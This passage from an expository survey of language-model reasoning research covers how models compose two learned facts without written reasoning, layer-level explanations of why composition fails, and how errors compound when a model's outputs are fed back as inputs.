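The paper's clearest success comes from questions that join an invented fact to a real one. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that Scala is the favourite programming language of a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, then asked who created her favourite language. The model had learned in pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala. No text connects Hassan-Virtanen with Odersky, so the model cannot have memorised the answer.

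Across 17 sets of invented facts and 63 types of question, the model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without writing anything before the answer. Its recall of the real facts meant it could hardly be expected to get more than 65% right, so it combined the facts in roughly three out of ten cases where it could recall both.

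This result shows that a language model can combine two separately learned facts in a single step. It also shows that fine-tuned facts can be used in at least some compositions, despite what the results for fictional couples might suggest. The team could not explain why one real fact makes such a difference, but preliminary experiments ruled out some simple explanations, such as the number of training passes and the number of wordings for each fact.

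Balesni and colleagues conclude that composition works as long as one of the facts is natural, but they tested only cases where the natural fact came second, and the order may matter. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models combine facts reliably when the second hop stays within the range of their training data, and fail when it falls outside, even if they know both facts. If that is right, models should succeed when an invented fact about someone's favourite language leads to the language's real creator, but often fail when a real fact about a person leads to an invented one.

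### Looking things up by number

In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, whose result on three-fact questions appeared in the first section, found that much larger models could answer a good share of hard two-hop questions about real facts. A typical question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Another asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium, and another asks for the motto of the 35th state to join the US.

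Greenblatt chose facts so unrelated that their combination is unlikely to occur in any text, and made sure that always giving the most common answer would score under 5%. The facts are well known. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered 99.7% of the questions about single facts, and 96.8% of the questions that combined them when it could reason before answering.

Models had to answer immediately, with no other words. In some runs the prompt also contained filler after the question, in the form of the numbers from 1 to 300:

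| Model | Two facts | Two facts, with filler | Three facts | Three facts, with filler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4, from 2023, got 9.7% of the two-fact questions and 3.9% of the three-fact questions. Every model was at or near chance on four facts. (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since managed four to five, as a later section describes.)

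These questions resemble the ones on which models did worst in 2024, because both usually require a model to derive a number and then use it to look something up, often a prizewinner. GPT-4 scored 9.7%, close to GPT-4o's 5.7% on Yang and colleagues' year questions, although the tests differ in many details. Gemini 3 Pro's 46% without filler therefore looks like real progress on the hard kind of question. Within the model families available in 2024, larger models had done only slightly better than smaller ones.

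Greenblatt also asked Gemini 3 Pro for the sum of two facts, such as the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which Leonhard Euler died, and it was right 89% of the time with filler. When asked for the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, it was right 36% of the time. A model can recall two independent facts and add them fairly reliably, but it has much more trouble when it must use the result to recall something else.

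The Gemini 3 Pro figures should be treated with caution because users cannot switch off the model's written reasoning. Greenblatt tried to prevent it by starting the model's answer for it, through a service that relays requests to Google, and marked any reply that came back with reasoning as wrong. This unusual set-up may have lowered the scores. The model may also have sometimes reasoned without the service passing the reasoning on, which would have raised them. Greenblatt put the chance of a large overestimate from this at a bit under 10%. If the model had been doing hidden reasoning, it should have done well on questions combining four facts, but it did not. Raising the 20-token limit on replies also made little difference to the results. Claude Opus 4 did not have this problem, and filler nearly doubled its score on questions combining two facts.

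The scores also depend on which facts a test uses. When Greenblatt restricted the questions to facts that seemed better known, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%.

### What counting to 300 adds

Filler is useful to researchers because it isolates one possible benefit of splitting a task, which is that the network gets more positions at which to compute. The numbers from 1 to 300 are the same for every question, so they don't give the model an intermediate result, and they come with no training signal for the steps.

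As an earlier section explained, filler lets a model do more computation in parallel but doesn't add sequential steps. So if Gemini 3 Pro can answer a question with filler, it must have enough layers for both lookups. When it fails the same question without filler, the cause cannot be a lack of sequential steps.

Some large commercial models can use filler text without special training, unlike the small network in the first section. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, found that using a count to 300 as filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on fairly easy competition mathematics from 45% to 51%. Lorem ipsum text and repeating the problem five times worked equally well. Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, was the earliest model to benefit measurably. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o gained nothing from filler or repetition on generated arithmetic problems.

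*Reading Between the Dots* extends the finding to open models on two-hop questions, such as what is the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. With filler, DeepSeek V3 improved from 61% to 70% and Kimi K2 from 69% to 75%. Filler placed before the question did not help. This is consistent with the model using the filler positions to work on the question, since a language model processes text from left to right and cannot work on a question it has not reached.

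There is also direct evidence that the model's internal states at the dots hold information specific to the question. On problems that add a recalled fact to a given number, the team copied DeepSeek V3's internal states at the dots from one problem into another with a different fact. The model then gave the first problem's answer in 13% of cases, and in most others that answer ranked much higher among the model's possible answers than before. The team could recover 82–94% of the intermediate values from the model's internal states, even though its text showed only a row of dots.

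Not every gain from filler comes from extra computation, however. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tried 17 kinds of filler and found that the best kind depended on the model, the task and the number of examples in the prompt. When Qwen3-235B multiplied four-digit numbers without examples, filler still helped after the researchers blocked the filler positions from accessing anything before them, so those positions could not have been processing the question. With Qwen3.5-397B, filler made of lists of animals or fruits reduced multiplication accuracy from around 90% to almost nothing, because the model stopped giving short answers.

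The effect is uneven even within Gemini 3 Pro. On Greenblatt's generated arithmetic problems, counting to 100 lowered its score from 53% to 32%, while repeating the problem raised it to 68%. Filler may have led the model to return written reasoning more often, which Greenblatt's method marks as wrong. The rise from 46% to 60% on questions that combine two facts is good evidence that the model can compute while processing meaningless text, but another prompt could easily change the size of the rise.

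### Seven sentences

Language models learn even the simplest two-hop reasoning very slowly from general text. Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) describes 64 language models, with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, trained from scratch on one to two trillion tokens of high-quality web text. One of its tests needs no outside knowledge. The prompt gives three people's birth years, such as "Ann was born in 1987", and links three more people to them with sentences like "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". The model must then complete a sentence giving Bob's year of birth.

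Almost every model scored within five percentage points of the 33.3% expected from guessing among the three years. Only the transformers with 8 billion weights did clearly better, at about 50%, and they lost most of this advantage when Allen-Zhu scattered 500 tokens of unrelated text among the sentences. All the models could find a birth year stated directly in the prompt, with at least 99.1% accuracy when there was no unrelated text.

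Even the 50% is hard to interpret. A model would score 50% if it combined the two facts in a quarter of cases and guessed among the three years in the rest, since 0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.5. It would also score 50% if it could always rule out one wrong year and guessed between the other two. The test shows that some ability is emerging at this size, but not whether it is the ability to combine the facts.

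The failure of Allen-Zhu's models is surprising given Gemini 3 Pro's 60%, because they had the facts in the prompt, while Gemini had to recall them from memory. Having the facts in the prompt does make chaining easier for a frontier model. Greenblatt also gave Claude Opus 4.5 tables with all the facts it needed, so that it only had to match entries. With the problem and tables repeated in the prompt, it got every chain of two or three facts right and over 75% of chains of four.

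The obvious explanation is that models gain this ability late in training and with scale. Allen-Zhu expects that larger models trained on more text may do better, and that chains of three facts would need even larger training runs. Greenblatt's results follow the same pattern at a higher level of performance, where even the best model loses a large part of its score with each extra fact.

Scale is probably not the whole explanation, because the tests also differ in other ways. Allen-Zhu tested base models, which have only been pretrained, and gave them no worked examples. Greenblatt's best models had further training and generally had 10 or 20 examples in their prompts. Llama 3 8B is the same size as Allen-Zhu's largest models, but it had further training and was trained on far more text. It correctly answered some of the questions about fictional couples when the facts were in its prompt.

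The content of the training text also matters. In an earlier part of the series, Allen-Zhu trained transformers with under 100 million weights on artificial text full of multi-hop lookups. These transformers, which had a small added component that mixes information between neighbouring tokens, quickly became almost perfect at the lookups. A network about a hundredth of the size can therefore learn to chain facts in its prompt with enough practice in training. Web text apparently provides very little of this practice, and Allen-Zhu recommends adding simple two-hop examples early in pretraining.

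Practice did not have the same effect on facts held in memory. Balesni and colleagues gave GPT-4o 450 worked triplets, each in 30 wordings, but it still could not combine the other invented facts it had learned.

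## Why do models fail to use facts they know?

When a model can recall both facts behind a two-hop question but still answers it wrong, the second lookup has usually failed. The model identifies the bridge entity, which links the two facts, partway through its layers, so only the remaining layers can use it. If those layers do not store the second fact, the lookup fails, even though earlier layers supply the same fact when the model is asked for it directly. The evidence for this explanation is strong in small networks trained from scratch, but large language models probably fail for several different reasons.

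### One question, layer by layer

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) traces how six open language models complete prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The performer, John Lennon, is the bridge entity, and the answer is Yoko Ono. A transformer keeps an internal state for every token of the prompt. In each layer, attention updates these states, and then a component called an MLP updates them again. Models seem to recall many of their facts in the MLPs.

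When a model succeeds, it typically goes through three stages. In the early layers, the state at "Imagine" comes to represent John Lennon. In the middle layers, attention carries this information to the last token, "is". In the later layers, the state at "is" comes to represent Yoko Ono.

A model can work out the bridge too late for the layers that store the second fact to use it. Suppose that only layers 5 to 8 of a 32-layer model store Lennon's marriage. If the prompt names John Lennon, the name is available from the first layer, and layers 5 to 8 can supply the answer. With the two-hop prompt, the model might not work out the name until layer 9, after those layers have run. If the model writes "John Lennon" before answering, the name enters at the first layer on the next pass, and the lookup works as usual.

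### A first hop that improves with size

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested the two hops separately, using 45,595 prompts and three sizes of LLaMA-2. For the first hop, they changed a prompt so that it pointed to the bridge entity, for example by replacing "the singer of 'Thriller'" with "the singer of 'Superstition'", and checked whether the model's internal state gave more weight to Stevie Wonder's name. In a second version, they changed the relation instead of the song.

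For the second hop, they nudged the internal state towards Stevie Wonder's name. They then checked whether the model's answer about the singer's mother moved closer to the one it gives when the prompt names Stevie Wonder. Chance is 50% throughout, and these are the results at each model's best layer:

| Model size | First hop, song changed | First hop, relation changed | Second hop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
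| 7 billion weights | 71% | 63% | 64% |
| 13 billion | 72% | 64% | 65% |
| 70 billion | 78% | 76% | 61% |

On average, only the first hop gets stronger with model size, but results vary widely between types of question. In the largest model, the second hop exceeded 80% for only five of the 52 types, one of which was naming the president of the country with a given anthem. This fits the later finding, described in the previous section, that models combine facts well when the bridge is a country.

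The percentages measure how often a change went in the expected direction, not accuracy. The trend also covers only one family of models from 2023, and Greenblatt's tests show that much newer models are considerably better at the whole task.

### Sending the bridge back to an earlier layer

Biran and colleagues tested when a model has identified the bridge by copying an internal state from the two-hop prompt into a second prompt that leads the model to describe what the state represents. They counted the bridge as present if the description named John Lennon. They could read the bridge at the end of the first hop in 41–78% of cases, depending on the model. The rate was often almost as high when the model answered wrongly, which means that many failures happen after a successful first hop.

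The team then tried a repair called back-patching. They ran a prompt that the model had got wrong, copied the state at one token from a later layer, and ran the prompt again with that state inserted at an earlier layer. This lets the earlier layers work on a result that they would normally never receive. The table shows where the bridge first became readable, on average, and how many failures the better of two insertion points could repair:

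| Model | Layers | Bridge readable, right answers | Bridge readable, wrong answers | Failures repaired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | layer 8.9 | layer 9.1 | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% |

Biran and colleagues conclude that models often identify the bridge entity too late, after the layers that could have used it. The timing only partly supports this, because the bridge entity appeared clearly later in wrong answers than in correct ones for three of the six models, but at about the same layer or slightly earlier for the other three.

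The repair rates are better evidence, but they are upper limits. A failure counted as repaired if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a 32-layer model has 496 pairs, so some repairs could be due to chance. Back-patching also runs part of the network twice, so a repair may come from the extra computation as well as from access to facts in the earlier layers. The other two benefits of splitting a task can't explain the repairs, because back-patching adds no training and does not turn the bridge into a clean symbol.

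### Two routes to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers reported finding a composed route and a direct one side by side in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". They approximated its internal activity with a large set of features, patterns that each tend to stand for something recognisable, and traced which features influenced which.

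The model reached "Austin" by two routes. In one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". In the other, the Dallas features promoted "Austin" directly. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The Texas features therefore affected the answer, which the researchers could not have shown by only reading the features. The direct route is the kind of association that filtered tests are meant to exclude, and both routes can contribute to the same correct answer.

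The layer-by-layer account fits longer chains less well. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of readout as Biran and colleagues to examine questions that GPT-J and Llama 3 8B answered correctly. On four-hop questions, the final answer first became readable in Llama 3 at layer 4.2 on average, and the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. An answer that appears before the first bridge entity cannot have come from working through the hops in order.

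Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many facts loosely related to the question and later layers select the relevant one. On this view, models fail when they recall the later facts too weakly or select the wrong one. The early answers may be direct associations, like the one between Dallas and Austin, which would matter more when a chain is too long for the model to follow. The team found no such inversion on two-hop questions, so the three-stage account still holds there.

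### A circuit that forms after long training

Researchers rarely know which facts appeared together in a large model's training data. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, avoided this problem by training eight-layer transformers from scratch on invented facts. They trained their main network on 40,000 facts, 20 for each of 2,000 entities. They included 5% of these facts in training only individually, never as part of a two-hop question. They built about 274,000 two-hop training questions from the other 95%.

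After 14,000 training steps, the network answered over 99% of its training questions correctly, but it had never got more than 9.2% of new two-hop questions right. With more training, it became almost perfect on new combinations of the 95%, though this took about 50 times as many steps as fitting the training questions. Such delayed generalisation is called grokking. On questions built from the other 5%, accuracy stayed at zero even after two million steps.

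To see what had changed, Wang and colleagues swapped internal states between questions and measured the effect on the answer. The trained network finds the bridge in the layers up to the fifth and stores it at the position of the first relation. The layers above the fifth combine the bridge with the second relation and look up the answer. When grokking began, the bridge was already readable but had very little influence on the answer, so grokking mostly built the second lookup.

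The network eventually switches from memorising to composing, possibly because composing requires storing fewer entries. Memorising everything means storing 40,000 single facts and 274,000 two-hop answers, while composing takes at most two copies of each single fact, or 80,000 entries. Training penalises large weights, which favours the smaller solution in the long run. Consistent with this explanation, grokking sped up with a stronger penalty and with more two-hop questions per single fact. With 18 two-hop questions per fact, the network reached 96.7% on new questions before it had finished fitting its training set.

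The same count explains the failure on the other 5%. Storing a fact in the upper layers has no benefit during training if the fact never serves as a second hop, so the upper layers do not store it. Wang and colleagues checked that the network still found the right bridge on these questions, so the failure is in the second lookup.

A good control is a comparison task in which the network had to identify which of two entities has the higher value of an attribute such as age. The network can look up both values at the same time in its lower layers and compare them in higher layers, so it needs only one copy of each fact. After long training, it succeeded even on facts it had never used in a comparison. Training on facts only individually is therefore not an obstacle in itself, but it becomes one when one lookup depends on the result of another.

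### Learning each fact twice

If the upper layers need their own copies of facts, two-hop questions should use more of a network's capacity. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) tested this with networks of 250,000 to 15 million weights. The test relied on an earlier finding that a well-trained transformer can store about two bits of factual information per weight.

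Suppose there are 10,000 people, each with 17 relations to other people. Naming one person out of 10,000 takes log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits, and there are 170,000 facts. Leaving aside the people's names and other attributes, the three possible methods need very different numbers of weights:

| Method | Bits to store | Weights at two bits each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One set of facts, used for both hops | 2.3 million | 1.1 million |
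| Two sets, one for each hop | 4.5 million | 2.3 million |
| Every two-hop answer stored separately | 38 million | 19 million |

For networks that answered immediately, the measured capacity best fitted the method that uses two sets of facts. When networks wrote out the bridge first, capacity came close to what a single set would allow. This matches the layer-by-layer account, because a written bridge goes back in at the first layer, so one set of facts can serve both hops.

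The claim needs some caution. Johnston and colleagues measured about 1.6 bits per weight on single facts instead of two, and their curves bend in ways that a simple capacity limit does not predict. A trained readout found the bridge no more easily in networks that composed than in networks that memorised, so their evidence is mainly the capacity measurements and which questions the networks could answer.

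Johnston and colleagues disagree with later work on that second point. In their experiments, a fact worked in a given position, first hop or second, only if it had appeared in that position in training. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* used Wang and colleagues' set-up and found that this requirement holds only for the second hop. A fact trained only on its own eventually worked as a first hop, though later in training than the others. The results may differ because Johnston and colleagues' networks were near the limit of their capacity. The Scala example in the previous section also supports the later finding, since the invented fact was the first hop and had never appeared in any combination.

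The same paper shows why training on a single fact does not teach it to the upper layers. When a question concerns one fact, the network has usually found the answer by the fifth layer. A simple linear formula can predict the network's final state from its state at that layer almost perfectly, which suggests that the upper layers only pass the answer on. The formula is much less accurate on two-hop questions because the upper layers must also look up a fact.

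These small networks therefore need a usable copy of a fact in their upper layers before the fact can serve as a second hop, and "learning a fact twice" is accurate in that sense. Nobody has shown that large language models store each such fact twice.

### How many combined examples it takes

A network needs many examples to learn composition, even when every fact appears in the right position. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained the smallest GPT-2 model from scratch on facts about 500 invented people with 20 relations each. They arranged the people in five levels, with every relation leading one level up and every question starting at the bottom, so each fact always serves as the same hop.

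The network needed 20,000 examples to learn two-hop questions, about 200,000 for three-hop questions and about two million for four-hop questions. It answered only 6.3% of new four-hop questions correctly when trained on half of the two million examples, compared with 100% when trained on all of them. The number of possible questions grows even faster than the number of examples needed, so the share needed fell from half of all two-hop questions to a quarter of three-hop questions and an eighth of four-hop questions.

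Yao and colleagues traced most of this need for extra data to the number of ways to combine relations. When they allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, the network learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000 examples. Introducing shorter chains first also reduced the data needed, but the amount still grew with the number of hops. The number of layers had to increase too, roughly in proportion to the number of hops.

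Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, tested whether training on combined facts about some people helps models combine facts about others. They wrote short biographies of 100,000 fictional people and gave each person a friend and an enemy. For one group, the pretraining text also combined facts, for example by giving the birthday of someone's friend. The text about the other group contained only single facts. GPT-2 models pretrained without combined facts recalled about 97% of single facts but answered only about 1% of two-hop questions correctly.

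Adding combined facts in various formats raised two-hop accuracy to as much as 76% in the first group but never above 2% in the second. Accuracy also depended on the wording of the combinations, reaching 54% with sentences that left out the bridge, as the test questions do, but staying at 2% with sentences that always named it.

Not all of the 76% is evidence of composition, because the pretraining text had already combined facts about the people in the first group, and the model could have stored some of those combinations as direct associations. Karmim and colleagues also interpret the result this way. Their design keeps the two groups of people completely separate, so neither hop for the second group had ever appeared in a combination. The design therefore confirms that exposure matters but cannot show which hop needs it.

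### Four attempts at a repair

If the upper layers lack the second fact, one remedy is to train them on it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* continued training only the layers from the fifth upwards, using single facts presented as internal states instead of ordinary tokens. Accuracy on the failing questions rose substantially, although the training included no new two-hop questions. This is close to a direct test of the missing-copy explanation, but the remedy requires an extra stage of training.

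Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, changed only the training text. Alongside the usual version of each single fact, they added a second version with a meaningless placeholder, which put the fact's relation in the position of the second relation in a two-hop question. In a network with 200 entities and 20 relations, this raised two-hop accuracy on previously failing facts to 100%.

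The repair did not improve accuracy when only the failing facts appeared in the new position, and without two-hop examples the network did not learn to compose any facts. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the familiar facts link the new format to the procedure the network learned from two-hop questions. We cannot tell from accuracy alone whether the network then makes second copies of the facts or finds a way to use the first ones.

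Balesni and colleagues speculated that a network may represent Hay, the spouse in their invented example, in one way as an answer and in another as the subject of a question. The first lookup would then produce something that the second cannot use. Lin and colleagues' identity bridge targets this possible mismatch by training the network to map each bridge entity to itself, so that it learns to output "Hay" when given "Hay".

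*Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that these examples bring the two representations together and that two-hop reasoning fails without the examples. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports signs that large language models learn such a mapping during pretraining.

The proof does not extend to networks in general, because Wang and colleagues' networks learned to compose without identity examples. According to Venuto and Venuto, Lin and colleagues used a simple dataset in which all the second-hop facts appeared in the second position, and they attributed their success to a direct association between subject and answer. In Venuto and Venuto's harder setting, models trained on identity examples without two-hop practice did not learn to compose.

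The last repair makes the upper and lower layers share their weights. Wang and colleagues gave the last four layers of their network the same weights as the first four, so that any fact the lower layers learned was also available higher up. The network then began to succeed on the facts that had always failed, though it learned these much more slowly than the others. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* repeated this with two designs of transformer, on symbols and on sentences built from real facts in Wikidata:

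| Network and data | Second fact never practised in combination | Neither fact practised in combination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-style, symbols | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-style, symbols | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-style, real facts | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-style, real facts | 74% | 62% |

Without sharing, the GPT-style network stayed near chance on both kinds of question with symbols. The shared version still applies eight layers and has fewer separate weights, so neither extra computation nor extra storage explains the gain. It also has no targets for the bridge and never writes it out. What sharing does provide is reuse of the same facts, and it also pushes the network to keep the bridge in a form that the lower layers can read. The similarity between the bridge's state at layer 5 and the same entity's state at layer 1 rose from about 0 to 0.81, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. (A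 later section covers language models that loop their layers on a larger scale.)

### Missing or out of reach?

In the small networks, both descriptions are true. The fact is missing from the upper layers and present in the lower ones, but the model identifies the bridge entity too late to look up the fact there. The important disagreement is over whether a repair must give the later layers new knowledge or let the model reach knowledge it already has. Training the upper layers does the first, sharing weights does the second, and both help.

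The filler results in the previous section suggest that large models sometimes fail to access facts they hold. Filler adds neither facts nor sequential steps, so if it lets Gemini 3 Pro compose an answer that it otherwise misses, the model must already hold the second fact in a layer after the bridge and fail to access it without filler. For questions that the model fails with or without filler, a missing copy of the second fact remains a good explanation.

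A more direct test would use the single question "The spouse of John Lennon is" and control the layer at which the name becomes available. Researchers could hide the name from the early layers and insert a state representing John Lennon at layer 10, then at layer 11, and so on. The last layer at which the model still answers correctly would show how late it can use the fact. If the model passes this test at layer 20 but fails the two-hop question with the bridge present at layer 12, the later layers have the fact, and the problem is the form of the bridge or its delivery to the last token. If it fails from layer 10 onwards, the later layers lack a usable copy of the fact. Researchers would need to test states from both a two-hop run and a plain mention of the name, because failure with only one would suggest that the state's form is the problem.

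Back-patching would also be a stricter test if researchers chose the two layers in advance, using separate questions, and included questions whose second fact the model does not know. If back-patching appeared to repair many of those too, luck would explain part of the 36–66%. Researchers could test for double storage by deleting a fact from the early layers. If the model could no longer name Lennon's spouse when asked directly but still answered the question about "Imagine", it would have to hold either a second copy of that fact or a direct link from the song to Yoko Ono. Questions about several other works by Lennon whose titles rarely appear near Ono's name would help to distinguish the two.

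## What goes wrong when outputs become inputs?

Feeding an output back as input passes on any mistake in it, so small errors add up. Burtsev's networks predicted cellular automata better one step at a time than directly, but a model that gets 99% of its steps right will usually fail somewhere in a task of 100 steps. Language models can also become less accurate when their input contains their own earlier mistakes. The length of task a model can complete also depends on how it is used. In 2025, a small language model solved a puzzle of more than a million moves without an error, using a harness that prompted it for one move at a time and chose each move by vote.

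### The arithmetic of long runs

If each step succeeds independently with probability p, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ equal to a success rate s and solving for n gives the longest run a model can complete at that rate:

n = ln s / ln p

| Accuracy per step | 100 steps all right | 1,000 steps all right | Length at which half the runs succeed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
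| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

Raising a model's accuracy on single steps from 99% to 99.9% makes the length of task it can complete ten times as great, though the gain looks marginal on a test of single steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that tests of short tasks can make progress seem slower than it is.

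Real errors are rarely independent. When they cluster in certain tasks, a model completes more long tasks than its average accuracy suggests. For example, a model that makes no errors on half of its tasks and gets 98% of steps right on the other half still averages 99% per step, but it completes 100 steps in about 57% of tasks, compared with 37% if every step had an independent 99% chance of being right. The model completes fewer long tasks when its accuracy falls during a run, either because the history grows longer or because mistakes in it lead to more mistakes.

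The formula also assumes that the first mistake makes the final output wrong. That is right for a running total, which stays wrong until another error happens to cancel the first. In other tasks, a mistake can disappear without a second error. If a network wrongly adds a live cell to an empty part of a Game of Life board, the cell has no neighbours and dies at the next step.

### Practising on correct inputs

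Networks that will run on their own outputs usually train on correct inputs. A language model learns to continue text from its training data, and a Game of Life network learns to update boards that really occur. Once the network runs alone, its inputs include its own mistakes, which may not have appeared in its training data. A program that learns to steer by copying a careful driver has the same problem. The driver stays in the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of steering back from the edge, and a program that drifts there is likely to drift further.

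Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose a learner makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations an expert would reach, and the task has T steps. In the worst case, every step after the first mistake is also wrong, so a first mistake at step t costs T − t + 1 wrong steps. The expected number of wrong steps is then at most

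ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2,

which is within their bound of εT². For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the sum is about 5 wrong steps, compared with 0.1 if mistakes had no effect on later steps.

The next year, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed letting the learner act, asking the expert for the right action in each situation the learner reached, and training on those answers. Under suitable conditions, the number of mistakes then grows only in proportion to T.

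Samy Bengio and colleagues tried a less demanding fix for networks that generate text in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015). At each position during training, the network randomly receives either the correct previous word or its own guess, and it receives its own guesses more often as training goes on. But the target still comes from the original sentence, even when the guess has changed what should follow. On the Game of Life, such a network would receive a board with a wrong cell and have to predict the successor of the correct board, which contradicts the rule it is meant to learn. Ferenc Huszár pointed out the same year that the method can lead to the wrong model even with unlimited data.

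This mismatch between training and use cannot cause the first error in a network that outputs exact symbols, because until then the network receives only correct inputs, just as in training. The mismatch can only lead to more errors afterwards. If a task counts as failed after one wrong step, the failure rate therefore depends only on how accurate the network is when all its previous steps are correct. In networks that pass on raw numbers, the mismatch can contribute to the first error, because small deviations can build up before any error is visible.

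### Nearly every cell right

Guo and Liu (2026), in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, measured how much high per-cell accuracy can overstate a network's ability to predict whole sequences of boards. Each world is an 8 × 8 grid with joined edges and one of 262,144 rules of the same kind as the Game of Life. A network sees eight successive boards and predicts the next eight. A rollout counts as correct only if all 512 predicted cells (8 boards of 64 cells) are right. In the main test, the rules do not occur in training, so the network has to infer each one from the boards it sees. Guo and Liu kept only worlds in which those boards show every case the network will need.

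A standard convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole grid, predicted 96.3% of cells correctly one step ahead but completed only 18.9% of rollouts. Even if 99.9% of cells were right and errors were independent, about 40% of rollouts would contain an error (1 − 0.999⁵¹² ≈ 0.40).

The actual network would have done far worse if its errors were independent, since 0.963⁵¹² is about four in a billion. Its errors must therefore be concentrated in some worlds. A better network in the same study suggests one reason. Whenever that network was not perfect, it had failed to learn to recognise one of the two rarest cases in the rule table, each of which covers about 0.2% of cells. Such a network still gets a whole rollout right if the case it hasn't learned does not come up.

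On unseen rules, the standard network's single-step predictions were inexact, and feeding its boards back as inputs exposed the errors. Feeding boards back was not the underlying problem, because the same network completed every rollout when it trained on the Game of Life alone and did not have to infer a rule.

Guo and Liu found three separate weaknesses in standard networks and a small repair for each:

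| Change | Test | Exact rollouts before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number cells by row and column instead of in one long sequence | Game of Life, small transformer | 39.1% | 100% |
| Give each cell its 3 × 3 neighbourhood from the previous board | unseen rules, small transformer | 25.8% | 99.9% |
| Finish each board before using it for the next | Game of Life, diffusion model | 42.2% | 99.9% |

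The first two repairs make each single step more accurate. When the positions formed one long sequence, 95% of the transformer's errors fell on the border cells, where a neighbour on the joined edge is an unusual distance away in the sequence. The second repair puts each situation next to what followed it, so the network can look up what happened the last time a cell was in the same situation.

The third repair concerns the feedback itself. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over several passes. The standard version removes noise from all eight future boards together, so each board depends on earlier ones that are still changing. Guo and Liu instead had the model finish the first board, keep it unchanged, and use it to produce the second, and so on. Both versions used the same weights and eight passes.

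So neither extra training nor extra computation can explain the rise from 42.2% to 99.9%. The likely cause is that each board now starts from a clean, settled version of the one before. The trained network did not get one more board right with each joint pass. A network that had learned the exact rule could have, so eight joint passes could in principle have worked too.

How much fixing each frame helps depends on the task. On simulated billiards without collisions, joint generation already completed 99.2% of rollouts, and fixing each frame raised this to 100%. A ball's later position follows directly from its current position and velocity, while a later Game of Life board generally has to be worked out through the boards in between. Fixing each board still completed 99.1% of rollouts when each displayed board was two rule steps after the last, but at four rule steps both methods failed in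 most worlds.

Training made a large difference for another diffusion model, which was tested on unseen rules. With the same weights, it completed 4.5% of rollouts when it removed noise from all the boards together and 27.9% when it finished them in order. When Guo and Liu also trained it on the inputs it would receive when working in order, with clean earlier boards and one noisy board to predict, it completed 99.4%. Its own boards were almost always right, so they closely matched the correct earlier boards used in training.

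### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues tested language models on a task in which every step is easy. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The model doesn't need outside knowledge or a plan.

Nearly all the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested were close to perfect on the first turn, which is easier than the rest because the total starts at 0 and the model only has to copy a number. Yet when the models had to answer without written reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, got through turn 15 without a mistake in fewer than half its runs. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would give the same result. Larger models went considerably longer without a mistake than smaller ones, although the task requires no knowledge that a small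 model lacks.

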